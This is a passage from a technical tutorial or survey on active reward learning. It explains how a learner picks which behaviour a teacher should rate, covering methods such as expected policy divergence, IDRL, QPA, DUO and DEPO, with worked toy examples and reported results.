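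### Imagining a rating before asking for it

Daniel and colleagues designed an acquisition function for exactly this purpose, which they call *expected policy divergence*. Their robot models the teacher's ratings with the Gaussian process described earlier. For each outcome $o$ that it might ask about, it goes through four steps:

1. It imagines a rating $R$ that its reward model considers plausible for $o$.
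2. It adds $R$ to its data and updates the reward model.
3. It updates its current policy with the new reward model, which gives a policy $\pi^*_R$.
4. It measures how far $\pi^*_R$ is from $\tilde\pi$, the policy it would get by updating without the rating.

The score is the average distance over the ratings the teacher might give:

$$\text{EPD}(o) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim p(R \mid o, D)}\Big[ D\big(\pi^*_R \,\|\, \tilde\pi\big) \Big].$$

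$D(\cdot\,\|\,\cdot)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ARC also uses. Both policies start from the current policy and take one update, so only the imagined rating can make them differ. The robot asks about the highest-scoring outcome if its score reaches a threshold $\kappa$. Otherwise it keeps practising.

The exact average would require a policy update for every possible rating. Daniel and colleagues get good results with two imagined ratings, one standard deviation above the prediction and one below it. They leave out a rating equal to the prediction because it wouldn't change any expected reward. They also subtract the teacher's noise from the standard deviation, so that the robot doesn't count changes that noise alone would cause.

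Suppose the delivery robot chooses routes with probability proportional to $e^{10\hat r}$. It currently takes the main road 73% of the time and the towpath 27%. It simulates two possible ratings for the towpath. A rating of 0.9 would raise the towpath's share to 73%, and a rating of 0.5 would lower it to 5%. The towpath's score is 0.32, compared with 0.02 for the main road and about 0.000003 for the cutting.

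But a large change in the policy isn't always a large improvement. If a robot always takes the route with the highest estimate, and two routes are estimated at 0.800 and 0.801, a slightly surprising rating could make it switch completely. It would gain almost nothing by switching, but the policy divergence would be as large as possible.

### Reaching, swinging and grasping

Daniel and colleagues compared expected policy divergence with *probability of improvement*, a standard rule that selects for rating the outcome most likely to beat the best one so far. They used simulated and real robots. The researchers themselves gave all the human ratings for the real robots.

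| Task | Teacher | Query rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a simulated arm | Program with added noise | Both | Similar scores, fewer ratings with policy divergence |
| Swinging up a simulated pendulum | Program with added noise | Both | Slightly better scores and less than half the ratings with policy divergence |
| Swinging up a real pendulum | Researchers | Policy divergence | Success in all three trials, with about 8 ratings on average |
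| Grasping a box with a real hand | Researchers | Probability of improvement | Success in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings |

The simulated arm had five joints and 100 control settings to learn. Its score was 1,000 points minus 100 for each unit of distance between its hand and the target. Daniel and colleagues set the thresholds so that both rules reached similar scores. The probability-of-improvement rule kept triggering requests for ratings after the arm's policy had stopped improving. The policy-divergence rule triggered more requests at the start and stopped at around attempt 400 of 900.

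In that test, the arm could request ratings only for its latest batch of attempts, and it paused requests if the top candidate already had a rating. Without these restrictions, probability of improvement needed almost twice as many ratings, while policy divergence needed about as many as before. The restrictions had helped prevent requests for ratings of outdated behaviour. Policy divergence already avoids such requests, because rating behaviour the policy no longer produces barely changes the next update.

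The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the robot had to swing it the other way first to build up momentum. On the real robot, Daniel and colleagues gave the reward model a measure of the pendulum's energy as well as its position. They found it hard to specify the right amount of energy by hand but easy to teach it through ratings. Policy divergence used eight ratings on the real pendulum, but they didn't test any other rule there, so we can't tell how many ratings it saved.

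The grasping results are evidence for learning from a few ratings, but they don't test policy divergence, which the experiment didn't use. The robot hand made 150 attempts per trial to lift a small box filled with metal, and its reward model used only the forces at the fingertips. In the third trial a thumb joint failed, and the hand had to find a new grasp. Most of that trial's extra ratings came after the failure, when the forces no longer resembled those from attempts already rated. A simple manually written reward also taught the hand to lift the box, but not to keep it upright.

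The researchers knew what their reward models needed to learn and which features the models used. Daniel and colleagues left tests with non-expert teachers to future work.

### Asking about the difference between two policies

Lindner and colleagues choose queries by what they reveal about returns. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), starts with a set $\Pi_c$ of policies that could turn out to be best. To build this set, the learner draws a goal at random from its current beliefs, finds the best policy for that goal, and repeats. It then picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain:

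$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi' \in \Pi_c} H\big[\,\hat G(\pi) - \hat G(\pi') \mid D\,\big].$$

$\hat G(\pi)$ is the learner's belief about the return of policy $\pi$, and $H$ is entropy. The learner then asks the question whose answer $y$ should reveal most about that difference:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q} I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2);\, y \mid q, D\big).$$

In the earlier example of the food-collecting robot, suppose the robot's uncertainty about each item's rating is independent and has a variance of 1. The cherry is on both routes and cancels out, so the difference in return between the routes is the apple's rating minus the corn's, which has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple cuts that variance to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then cuts it to 0.

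Lindner and colleagues considered asking for information about which policy is best. That would require a belief over every possible policy and waste queries on choosing between policies with nearly equal returns. IDRL avoids that waste because little uncertainty remains about the difference between two well-understood routes rated 0.800 and 0.801.

IDRL depends on a good set of candidate policies. Its formula picks the pair whose difference is most uncertain, but doesn't account for how likely the worse-looking policy is to be the better one. If the set included the railway cutting, IDRL would compare it with the towpath, because the variance of that difference is 0.29, against 0.04 for the difference between the towpath and the main road. Random draws almost always leave the cutting out of the set, because it would be the best route in fewer than one draw in 5,000.

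### How well policy-focused queries work

A program answered the queries in all of IDRL's tests. The clearest results come from two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The program rated short clips of behaviour from anywhere in the corridor. The table shows *regret* after 20 ratings, which is how much lower the learned policy's return was than that of a policy trained on the true reward.

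| Query rule | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |

IDRL's early queries were about clips near the start of the corridor, and its later queries were about clips farther along as the policy learned to travel farther. The other rules spread their queries along the whole corridor. But with frequent updates, IDRL took about 40 hours per run because it had to keep finding new candidate policies, while the others took 2 to 3 hours.

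In small test worlds, IDRL learned better policies than the other methods, even though its reward model usually had a larger average error over all states. If Lindner and colleagues had measured only the accuracy of the reward models, IDRL would have looked worse.

In one of those small worlds, a 10×10 grid, IDRL also did better than expected policy divergence. But the test used a faster version of policy divergence that considered only hypothetical ratings above the prediction. Daniel and colleagues had found in their own experiments that this shortcut requires more ratings from the teacher than considering one hypothetical rating above and one below. In a driving task, where the learner compared whole drives, IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain.

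IDRL's advantage was less consistent on eight larger simulated robot tasks, where the learner used a neural network and 1,400 comparisons. It learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. It also took about 80 hours per run instead of 20.

Zhang and colleagues have since tested a rule that needs less computation, called SURE (Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction). For each piece of recorded behaviour, it multiplies the reward model's uncertainty by a second number. That number estimates how much the current policy, starting from there, would visit situations like those it assigns the highest value. SURE uses it to predict where a good policy goes. Because this prediction may be wrong early on, SURE blends the second number with how often the behaviour appears in the recordings.

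Each figure is the share of recorded states that needed a rating before the learned policy reached 95% of the return it would get with every state rated. Each comes from 50 trials.

| Query rule | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| IDRL, adapted to recorded behaviour | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Reaching valued states only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
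| Random choice | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

Choosing by uncertainty alone barely beat random choice in the large maze, where much of the uncertainty concerned places that good routes never pass through. IDRL did well in both mazes but again had trouble with HalfCheetah, where it needed about six times as many ratings as random choice to reach 80% of the full return. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates of return when behaviour is more complicated. SURE also depends on estimates of value, but it did better on every task.

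The recordings were so large that even these small percentages come to roughly 1,400 ratings for HalfCheetah and 4,000 to 6,000 for the mazes. The ratings were also the exact simulated rewards, so the results are little evidence of how well SURE would work if a person made mistakes in the ratings.

### Goals that lead to the same behaviour

IDRL needs to find the best policy for many possible goals, which can be slow or impossible. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid this by letting the designer decide when two goals count as the same. The designer supplies a function $f(r,r')$ that is high when goals $r$ and $r'$ agree in the ways that matter. The learner then picks the query after which two goals drawn from its updated beliefs should agree most:

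$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{r,r' \sim P(\cdot \mid D, q, y)}\big[ f(r,r') \big].$$

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner wants either the dust gone or quiet, and either would or wouldn't want the cellar cleaned. The vacuum cleaner assigns equal probability to the four combinations, but the cellar is locked. One query would settle the first question, and another, about a recorded clip of a cellar being cleaned, would settle the second. Each query provides exactly 1 bit of information, so they tie on information gain.

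Now let $f$ be 1 if two goals lead to the same behaviour in this house and 0 if they don't. Before any query, two randomly drawn goals lead to the same behaviour half the time. After the query about dust and quiet they always do, but after the query about the cellar they still do only half the time. The learner therefore asks about dust and quiet, and needs no other query.

To apply the rule directly, the learner would have to update its beliefs for every query and every possible answer. Ellis and colleagues show that it can instead maximise

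$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r,r'}\big[P(y \mid q,r)\,P(y \mid q,r')\,f(r,r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(y \mid q,r)\big]},$$

where every average uses its current beliefs. One sample of goals is then enough to score all the queries. For the query about dust and quiet, each of the two answers contributes $\tfrac14 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, which gives the total of 1. Each answer about the cellar contributes $\tfrac18 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, for a total of ½.

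The experiments used three versions of $f$ to measure agreement between goals. The first was whether two goals predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second was a standard distance between rewards that ignores certain differences that don't affect the best policy. The third was whether the goals give similar relative scores to a list of possible behaviours. All three are stricter than checking only whether two goals have the same best behaviour. Ordinary information gain is also a special case, in which every detail of the goal counts.

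### What happens when the task changes?

A learner that asks only about what matters for its present task may learn little that helps with another. If someone removes a wall so that the food robot can reach the pear, the robot will have learned nothing about pears from IDRL. A robot that had used four queries to ask about all four items would already know what to do. Lindner and colleagues accept that IDRL might not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises, and suggest choosing queries for a range of environments instead.

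In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues show that a reward model can fail even when the task stays the same. They trained a HalfCheetah learner alongside its reward model, then froze the reward model and used it to train new learners from scratch. They varied the original learner's practice from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. With more practice, the original learner performed better, but the new learners performed worse.

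McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had seen too little bad behaviour. The clips came from a well-practised learner and were nearly all good, but a new learner starts out clumsy and needs guidance on how to improve. They chose the clips at random, so the experiment didn't directly test policy-focused queries, though such queries could concentrate the data in a similar way. In a small two-room world, new learners trained on a single reward model sometimes scored close to zero, while those trained on the average of five reward models always did at least as well as the original learner.

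A policy can also succeed even when the learned reward misrepresents the goal. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model that trained policies almost as well as the true reward did in two simulated environments, although it had learned to respond to the wrong features of the image. In a changed environment, it would have sent the learner to an object that destroys the goal, and the true return would have been zero.

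Ratings can also transfer successfully. After Daniel and colleagues taught the robot hand to grasp the box, it learned to grasp a wooden pestle reliably using only the six ratings from the first trial with the box. The reward model considered only fingertip forces, which were similar for both objects, though the pestle needed different finger positions. The pestle test was a single trial with an object of similar size, and the rule that looks for improvement had chosen which grasps to rate.

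Ellis and colleagues tested transfer more widely, with simulated answers that were right about 95% of the time. In one test, a learner had to find out where a patient wanted a robot to hold a spoon. Its queries were about the movements of one make of robot arm, but the designers planned to use the inferred goal on another. In the second, its queries were about posts from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, and it had to judge the writing in a philosophy forum. In both tests, the goals learned with their rule agreed better with the true goal in the new setting than those learned with information gain. But the function $f$ used examples from the new setting, which information gain could not use. The tests show that it helps to know in advance where the learner will use the inferred goal. They measured agreement between goals, not the performance of policies trained on them.

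If nobody knows what the next task will be, the value of extra ratings depends on whether the teacher will still be available. If she is, the food robot can ask about the pear when the wall comes down, and it will still have used one rating fewer than a thorough learner. If she has left by then, the thorough learner's extra ratings are worth having.

Sometimes people want to know the goal itself, for example to understand why an animal behaves as it does. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses demonstrations instead of ratings, offers a separate acquisition function for this purpose. That function may select demonstrations to pin down rewards in states already known to be worth avoiding, which would be wasteful if the aim were only a good policy. By contrast, the learner in *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) uses ratings to improve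 its policy but doesn't keep them or build a reward model, so it has no inferred goal to apply to another task.

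## Should the teacher rate what the learner does now or look beyond it?

A learner that practises for a million steps usually keeps a record of them, and much of that record shows behaviour it has since given up. The teacher may spend her time judging old mistakes if the learner picks queries from the whole record, but if it picks only from what it has just done, she sees only what it already does.

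### Queries about abandoned behaviour

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the poor performance of active query selection to queries about old behaviour. A query can be very informative about the reward model as a whole but concern states the current policy does not visit, a problem they call *query-policy misalignment*.

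The demonstration uses a simulated point crossing a square from near one corner to the opposite one. A program compared eight pairs of five-step stretches of movement, one pair at a time, and preferred the stretch that stayed closer to the goal. The learner used PEBBLE, a popular method that stores past behaviour and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. One version of the learner chose queries at random from past behaviour, another chose those on which an ensemble disagreed most, and a third chose only from recent movements. The first two typically chose stretches in places the current policy no longer went, and the third improved faster.

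To apply the remedy, the learner only has to keep a separate store of its last few runs, usually ten, and pick queries from it at random. Hu and colleagues combined this with two other changes in a method called QPA, which draws half of the experience used to train the policy from the same recent runs and cuts each answered comparison into 20 shorter ones. The table compares QPA's final scores with those of PEBBLE choosing queries by disagreement and those of a learner trained on the true reward.

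| Simulated task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged "cheetah", running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |

QPA had a higher average than PEBBLE in all 15 reported settings, but each average covers only five runs, and the standard deviations are often above 100. In a separate test on three tasks, recent queries alone improved PEBBLE considerably.

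Hu and colleagues also tried mixing the two approaches on simulated walking and running tasks, taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the full history and the rest from recent runs. Both mixtures did worse than recent queries alone. The researchers argue that a learner searching its history for well-rewarded behaviour finds it only by chance and wastes comparisons in the process.

How recent the behaviour should be depends on the task. A store of 50 runs brought no improvement when the four-legged robot was learning to run. A store of five runs was sometimes no better than a store of ten, perhaps because the clips were too alike. Hu and colleagues used 30 or 60 runs for three tasks with doors and drawers.

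A program made the comparisons in all these tests. In one small trial with the cheetah, two members of the research team made 100 comparisons instead, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE.

### What the next small step depends on

Many learners improve by changing their action probabilities slightly, in whatever direction raises the return fastest. That direction is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla G_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\, Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \Big].$$

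Each policy update averages only over what the current policy does. Reward model errors about situations the policy never reaches therefore don't affect the next update, but errors about situations it often visits may send the update in the wrong direction.

By the same formula, the update doesn't move the delivery robot that always takes the street towards the park, because the average doesn't include the park. Hu and colleagues prove an error bound only for the current policy, so the coverage ratio still matters for the next policy.

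Hu and colleagues' learner reaches new behaviour by acting partly at random. The algorithm that trains its policy gives it a small bonus for staying unpredictable, and the learner did worse when they removed that bonus. They therefore separate exploring with actions from exploring with queries. The learner first tries unfamiliar behaviour, then queries the teacher about it.

### Old behaviour that the learner would repeat

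A recent clip may show a random experiment that the learner would never repeat, and an old clip may show something it still does every day. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, therefore go by likelihood instead of age. For each recorded run $\tau$, their learner adds up the log-probabilities that its current policy gives to the recorded actions:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

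It then measures how many standard deviations each run is above the average, and samples runs in proportion to that number. It never samples runs below the average. For example, if four runs score −10, −20, −30 and −40, the average is −25, so the learner picks the first run 75% of the time, the second 25% of the time, and never the other two.

DUO cuts the sampled runs into short stretches, pairs them at random and puts the pairs through two filters. The first measures epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of three reward models. It drops a pair if all three predict that the teacher will prefer the same stretch, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. If the models put the probability that the teacher will prefer one stretch at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the gap is 0.5 and the pair ranks high. Probabilities of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 give a gap of 0.04, which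 suggests a near tie that the teacher would find hard to judge.

The other filter removes near-copies. It describes each pair by the predicted difference in reward at every step, groups similar pairs, and sends the teacher the pair nearest the centre of each group. Feng and colleagues chose predicted rewards over positions and movements because a robot can fall over in many ways that look different but are equally bad. The number of groups depends on how varied the pairs are, so DUO sends the teacher fewer pairs when they are alike.

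DUO had better final performance than PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods on five of seven simulated tasks, with five runs each and a program as the teacher. It finished slightly behind QPA on the running cheetah, and all the methods performed about equally well at opening a door. DUO needed only about 2,760 comparisons for the door task, while the others used almost all of their larger comparison budget. When the program sometimes gave wrong answers, QPA did slightly better than DUO on the four-legged robot.

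Some of DUO's advantage probably comes from timing. It uses fewer queries at a time, so its query budget lasts further into training. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' queries in the same way on the four-legged robot, those methods improved, but DUO stayed ahead. They also removed the likelihood score, the uncertainty filter and the diversity filter in turn, and found that each had contributed to the result.

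One person also trained the four-legged robot to stand up and wave its right hind leg, using 150 comparisons for each method. In ten attempts, the robot trained with DUO succeeded every time, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The person already knew the task, and PEBBLE lacks all three of DUO's parts, so we can't tell from this result how much the focus on current behaviour helped.

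### A reward in the next room

These learners could all try something new, but the one in *Which Rewards Matter?*, by Chaudhari and colleagues, has only a fixed recording, made by a policy that mixed expert and random actions. It can choose any recorded state to have labelled, and the label gives the simulator's exact reward for each recorded action in that state. The learner treats every unknown reward as zero and works out the best policy it can.

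With the *on-policy* rule, the learner works out a new policy after each label and picks the next state from those this policy would visit. The *uniform* rule picks states at random. The table shows average returns over 100 runs in two small grid worlds.

| States labelled | CliffWalk, on-policy | CliffWalk, uniform | CliffWalk, best selection | TwoRooms, on-policy | TwoRooms, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
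| 10% | −392 | −1,157 | −96 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 30% | −93 | −1,275 | −84 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 50% | −87 | −1,236 | −75 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 70% | −73 | −956 | −66 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 90% | −97 | −426 | −13 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

In CliffWalk, the learner must walk along a cliff edge to reach a goal. In the standard version, each step loses the learner 1 point and a fall loses it 100. Every true reward is therefore negative, so assuming a reward of zero for unlabelled squares makes them look better than they are. The learner heads for them and sometimes walks off the edge. Under the on-policy rule, the teacher is soon asked to rate the square where that happens, while the uniform rule leaves much of the edge unlabelled.

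However, −93 is a good score only compared with repeated falls. The shortest safe walk scores −13. A learner that wandered safely for 100 steps would score −100, and several of the paper's selection rules produced that score. The on-policy labels seem to have taught the learner to avoid the cliff without reliably teaching it to reach the goal.

TwoRooms has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. The learner starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Every other reward is zero, so the assumption that unlabelled squares have zero reward is almost always correct, and those squares don't attract the learner. The on-policy rule can use many labels just to confirm zeros.

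Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the result to *bottleneck states*, places that connect regions, such as the doorway. They rarely appear in the recording, so rules that follow common behaviour tend to miss them, and uniform choice is more likely to include them. But a label on the doorway can't help in this test, because the learner already assumes, correctly, that the reward there is zero. The learner needs a label on a square next to the goal. The doorway probably matters because few recorded movements get past it.

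The returns for uniform choice fit this explanation. If two squares lead into the goal, a random 30% of all the squares will include at least one of them about 51% of the time, a random 50% will include one 75% of the time, and a random 70% will include one 91% of the time. The actual returns were 0.53, 0.72 and 0.91.

The doorway's own label does matter with another learning method that was tested. That learner improves its behaviour only in labelled states and copies the recording everywhere else, so information about the goal has to travel back through an unbroken chain of labelled squares, including the doorway. With half the states labelled, none of the three selection rules tried with this method scored above 0.05.

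A rule called *guided* combines the approaches. It starts by picking states that are common in the recording and gradually moves towards states that lead to the most valuable one found so far. With half of TwoRooms labelled, it scored only 0.17, but this rose to 0.60 when a large part of its labels were chosen at random at the start. In another small world, where every move earns a reward, the same random start lowered its return from 7.1 to 6.5.

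Chaudhari and colleagues then searched for the best sets of labels, guided by the true return of each resulting policy. They found that the best sets include the goal and points along the best route. Where chance can knock the learner off that route, they also include nearby states so that it can find its way back. The best sets also include traps and other heavily penalised states early, even when the budget is small.

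All three patterns depend on where the best policy goes or what it must avoid. A learner's behaviour is a poor guide to that at first but a good one once it is nearly trained, so queries about current behaviour should become more useful as the learner improves.

### How current behaviour improves its own coverage

Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for language models trained on comparisons between their own answers. Let $r$ be an upper limit on the distance between the model's current weights and the ideal ones. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage ratio, measured in features, for any policy within that distance. After a fresh batch of $n$ comparisons, the new limit $r'$ satisfies, with high probability,

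$$r'^2 = A\,\frac{C(r)}{n},$$

where $A$ stands for constants and a slowly growing logarithm. A smaller $r$ gives better coverage, so the next batch reduces the error more than the last one did.

In the worst case, $C(r) = e^{2r}$. If we start from $r = 3$ and take $A = 1$ for simplicity, the limit falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21 and then 0.12 over four batches of 100 comparisons. If all 400 comparisons had come from the original policy, the limit would be 1.0.

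With batches of 40, the limit rises from 3 to about 3.2 after the first batch, so the theory no longer guarantees any progress. The threshold in this example is about 45 comparisons per batch. Above it, each batch improves the coverage of the next, and Kim and colleagues show that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a minimum that depends on the batch size.

For a final error of $\varepsilon$, a learner that asks only about its original policy's answers needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, where $C$ is the ratio at the start. One that keeps asking about its current answers needs about

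$$\max\!\big(C,\; R^2/\varepsilon^2\big)\,\ln(R/\varepsilon),$$

where $R$ is the starting distance. Poor initial coverage no longer multiplies the cost of accuracy, but the learner still has to pay for it at the beginning. Suppose the original policy gives the best answer once in a million attempts. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that any learner starting from such a policy may need about a million samples before it can learn to give that answer, even if it updates as it goes. The delivery robot that never enters the park has an infinite ratio, so no batch is large enough.

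They propose avoiding this problem by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed sampler designed in advance to cover every direction in the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on the original policy's coverage. The proof assumes that the learner knows the right features, and designing the sampler requires considering every possible answer to every prompt. Their experiments don't include this mixture.

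The experiments support using fresh answers over old ones. A model that learned to summarise online posts kept improving over five rounds of new answers, while a model trained five times on the first round's answers stopped improving early and then got worse. But the first model received five times as many labels, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. A separate reward model supplied the labels in both cases.

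### A bonus for poorly covered behaviour

A developer can reward the learner for producing unfamiliar answers itself, instead of bringing in answers from outside. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that chance variation in a model's answers isn't enough to find good ones when they are rare. After a few unlucky comparisons, the model may stop giving a kind of answer it has hardly tried, which is the hot stove effect again.

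Their method, DEPO, describes each pair of answers by the difference $\psi$ between their features, and keeps a running total of past comparisons, $V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$. The bonus for a new pair increases with

$$b = c\,\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi},$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are positive constants. Suppose the delivery robot has compared 99 pairs of routes that differ by 1 in tree cover and not at all in darkness. With $\lambda = 1$, $V$ is 100 for trees and 1 for darkness. Another pair that differs by 1 in tree cover gets $b = 0.1c$, and a pair that differs by 1 in darkness gets $b = c$. The robot therefore has a much stronger reason to try a dark route.

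With $d$ features, they prove that the total loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $d\sqrt{T}$. They also give a second bound for data that vary in every direction, in which this term becomes $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures variety in the least varied direction and is not the discount factor. The paper presents the second bound as an improvement, but it also assumes that $\psi$ has length at most 1. This makes $\gamma$ at most $1/d$, so the second bound is no smaller than the first.

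In the experiments, a preference model acted as the teacher for three rounds. DEPO's win rate on a set of general prompts was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for the same training without a bonus. Doubling the weight of the bonus lowered the win rate to 89.6%, worse than with no bonus. The gains were larger on programming problems, where automatic tests determined which of two programs was better. The share of medium-difficulty problems solved rose from 14.5% to 18.8%.

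With DEPO, the teacher still rates current behaviour. Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured a win rate of 92.5% when they drew both answers from the current model. When one came from the previous round's model and the other from the original model, the win rate was 91.7% and the average reward was clearly lower. The bonus changes what the model does, and so changes what the teacher rates. Hu and colleagues' learner works in much the same way, but with random actions instead of the bonus.

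### When to look beyond current behaviour

Whether the teacher needs to look beyond current behaviour depends largely on whether her ratings show the learner which small changes are improvements. Suppose the vacuum cleaner must make ten correct turns in a row to reach a dirty room, and it starts by guessing left or right at each. If the teacher approves each correct turn, it needs about two tries per turn, or 20 in all, so rating its current behaviour is enough. If she approves only when it arrives, it needs about 1,024 attempts on average to earn its first good rating, and rating one recorded visit to the room could save hundreds of them.

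Hu and colleagues' walking and running tasks are like the second case, because a slightly faster or steadier gait scores slightly higher. That may be why even 20% of queries from the full history did harm. TwoRooms is like the first case, but its labels came from a simulator. A human teacher might approve of a step towards the doorway, as she would if she were rating improvement. Current behaviour would then be much more informative than it was in Chaudhari and colleagues' test. This is a guess, because no experiment here had people rate behaviour in such a world.

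The learner also has to vary its behaviour enough. A robot that tries the park on one trip in 20 will soon give the teacher something to rate there. If a robot never tries the park, it should use some of its queries on other routes, even if that wastes a few.

Looking beyond current behaviour also makes more sense if the teacher will leave before training ends, or if someone will reuse the reward model to train a new learner from scratch, as McKinney and colleagues did.

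Exploring by acting can be too dangerous to allow, as with the delivery robot's flooded tunnel. The teacher must then judge a recording or a simulation instead.

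## How can the teacher rate behaviour the learner has never tried?

The delivery robot that always takes the street can get a rating for the tunnel in two ways. It can drive in while the teacher watches, or it can show her a simulation of itself driving in. If it drives in, she judges a real outcome, but a flooded tunnel could destroy the robot. The simulation is safe, but her judgement is useful only if the simulated tunnel resembles the real one.

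### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has to go and look, and has to pay each time it does. At every step it picks an action and decides whether to pay a fixed cost $c$ to see the reward. The action is just as good or bad if the learner doesn't pay, so unseen rewards still count. If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $u_t$ is 1 when the learner pays and 0 when it doesn't, it tries to maximise

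$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(R_t - c\,u_t\big)\Big].$$

The learner can ask only about what it is doing at that moment, and it gets the answer at once.

A rating is worth getting only if the learner will use it later. In the earlier example, knowing the towpath's true rating was worth about 0.04 per trip. Suppose the robot gives up 1 to see that rating, plus 0.1 on the trip itself because it expects the towpath to be worse than the main road. It then needs about 28 later trips to break even, so with ten trips left it should stay on the main road. If it took the towpath without seeing the rating, it would expect to lose 0.1 and would learn nothing it could use later.

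When the learner just picks one option at each step, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If it isn't worth asking now, it won't be worth asking at the next step, when the learner knows nothing new and has less time to use the answer.

Deciding when to stop asking for ratings is hard because ratings are often valuable only in combination. Suppose the teacher has called the street good 8 times out of 10 and the park good 3 times out of 5. One more "good" would raise the park to 67%, and one "bad" would lower the street to 73%, so no single rating would change the robot's choice. A learner that values ratings one at a time would stop here, although six good ratings in a row would put the park ahead. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many ratings the second-best option would need to catch up with the best. Their learner keeps asking for ratings while that many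 would cost less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In simulations with 10,000 choices, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked better across different costs.

Learning is also slower in the worst case. Normally, testing an option that is almost as good as the best adds almost nothing to the total loss, but here every informative test adds at least $c$. This loss can therefore grow in proportion to $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million steps.

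When states are connected, some ratings aren't worth requesting, however little effort they take. Krueger and colleagues built a corridor that forks only at its far end. The learner passes through the corridor whatever it decides, so only ratings of the two end states can help it choose. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the reverse case, where the fork comes at the start. Every reward then affects the first choice, so the learner should request ratings in every state.

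To tell these cases apart, Krueger and colleagues estimate each reward's value of information, VOI, as the expected gain in return per episode from knowing it. With $E$ episodes left, the learner asks about each state and action up to

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k\,E\;\mathrm{VOI}(s,a)}{c}$$

times, where $k$ sets how eager it is. In the corridor with a late fork, this did better than rules that asked equally often everywhere. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, it asked too often and did worse overall. With expensive ratings, a learner that never asked did remarkably well in the chain, probably because its optimistic starting beliefs happened to suit the task. Krueger and colleagues say that these small tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

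### When some rewards stay hidden

Active reinforcement learning assumes that paying always works, but a household robot's owner may be out, or its sensors may not cover every room. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this with two linked processes. The environment produces a reward $r^e$ for each action, as usual. The *monitor* determines whether the learner sees it, and has its own states (the owner is at home), actions (asking her to watch) and rewards (the cost of disturbing her). The learner observes

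$$\hat r^e \sim M(r^e, s^m, a^m),$$

where $s^m$ and $a^m$ are the monitor's state and the learner's monitoring action. The result is either a number or $\bot$, which means "not observed". The learner's aim is to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e$ and the monitor's reward $r^m$, including any $r^e$ it doesn't see. Spilling water is still bad when nobody is at home.

The learner may have to do something it would otherwise avoid in order to be observed. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the learner can press a button to turn on monitoring, but it then receives a penalty. The best policy is never to press the button, but the learner can't discover this without pressing it.

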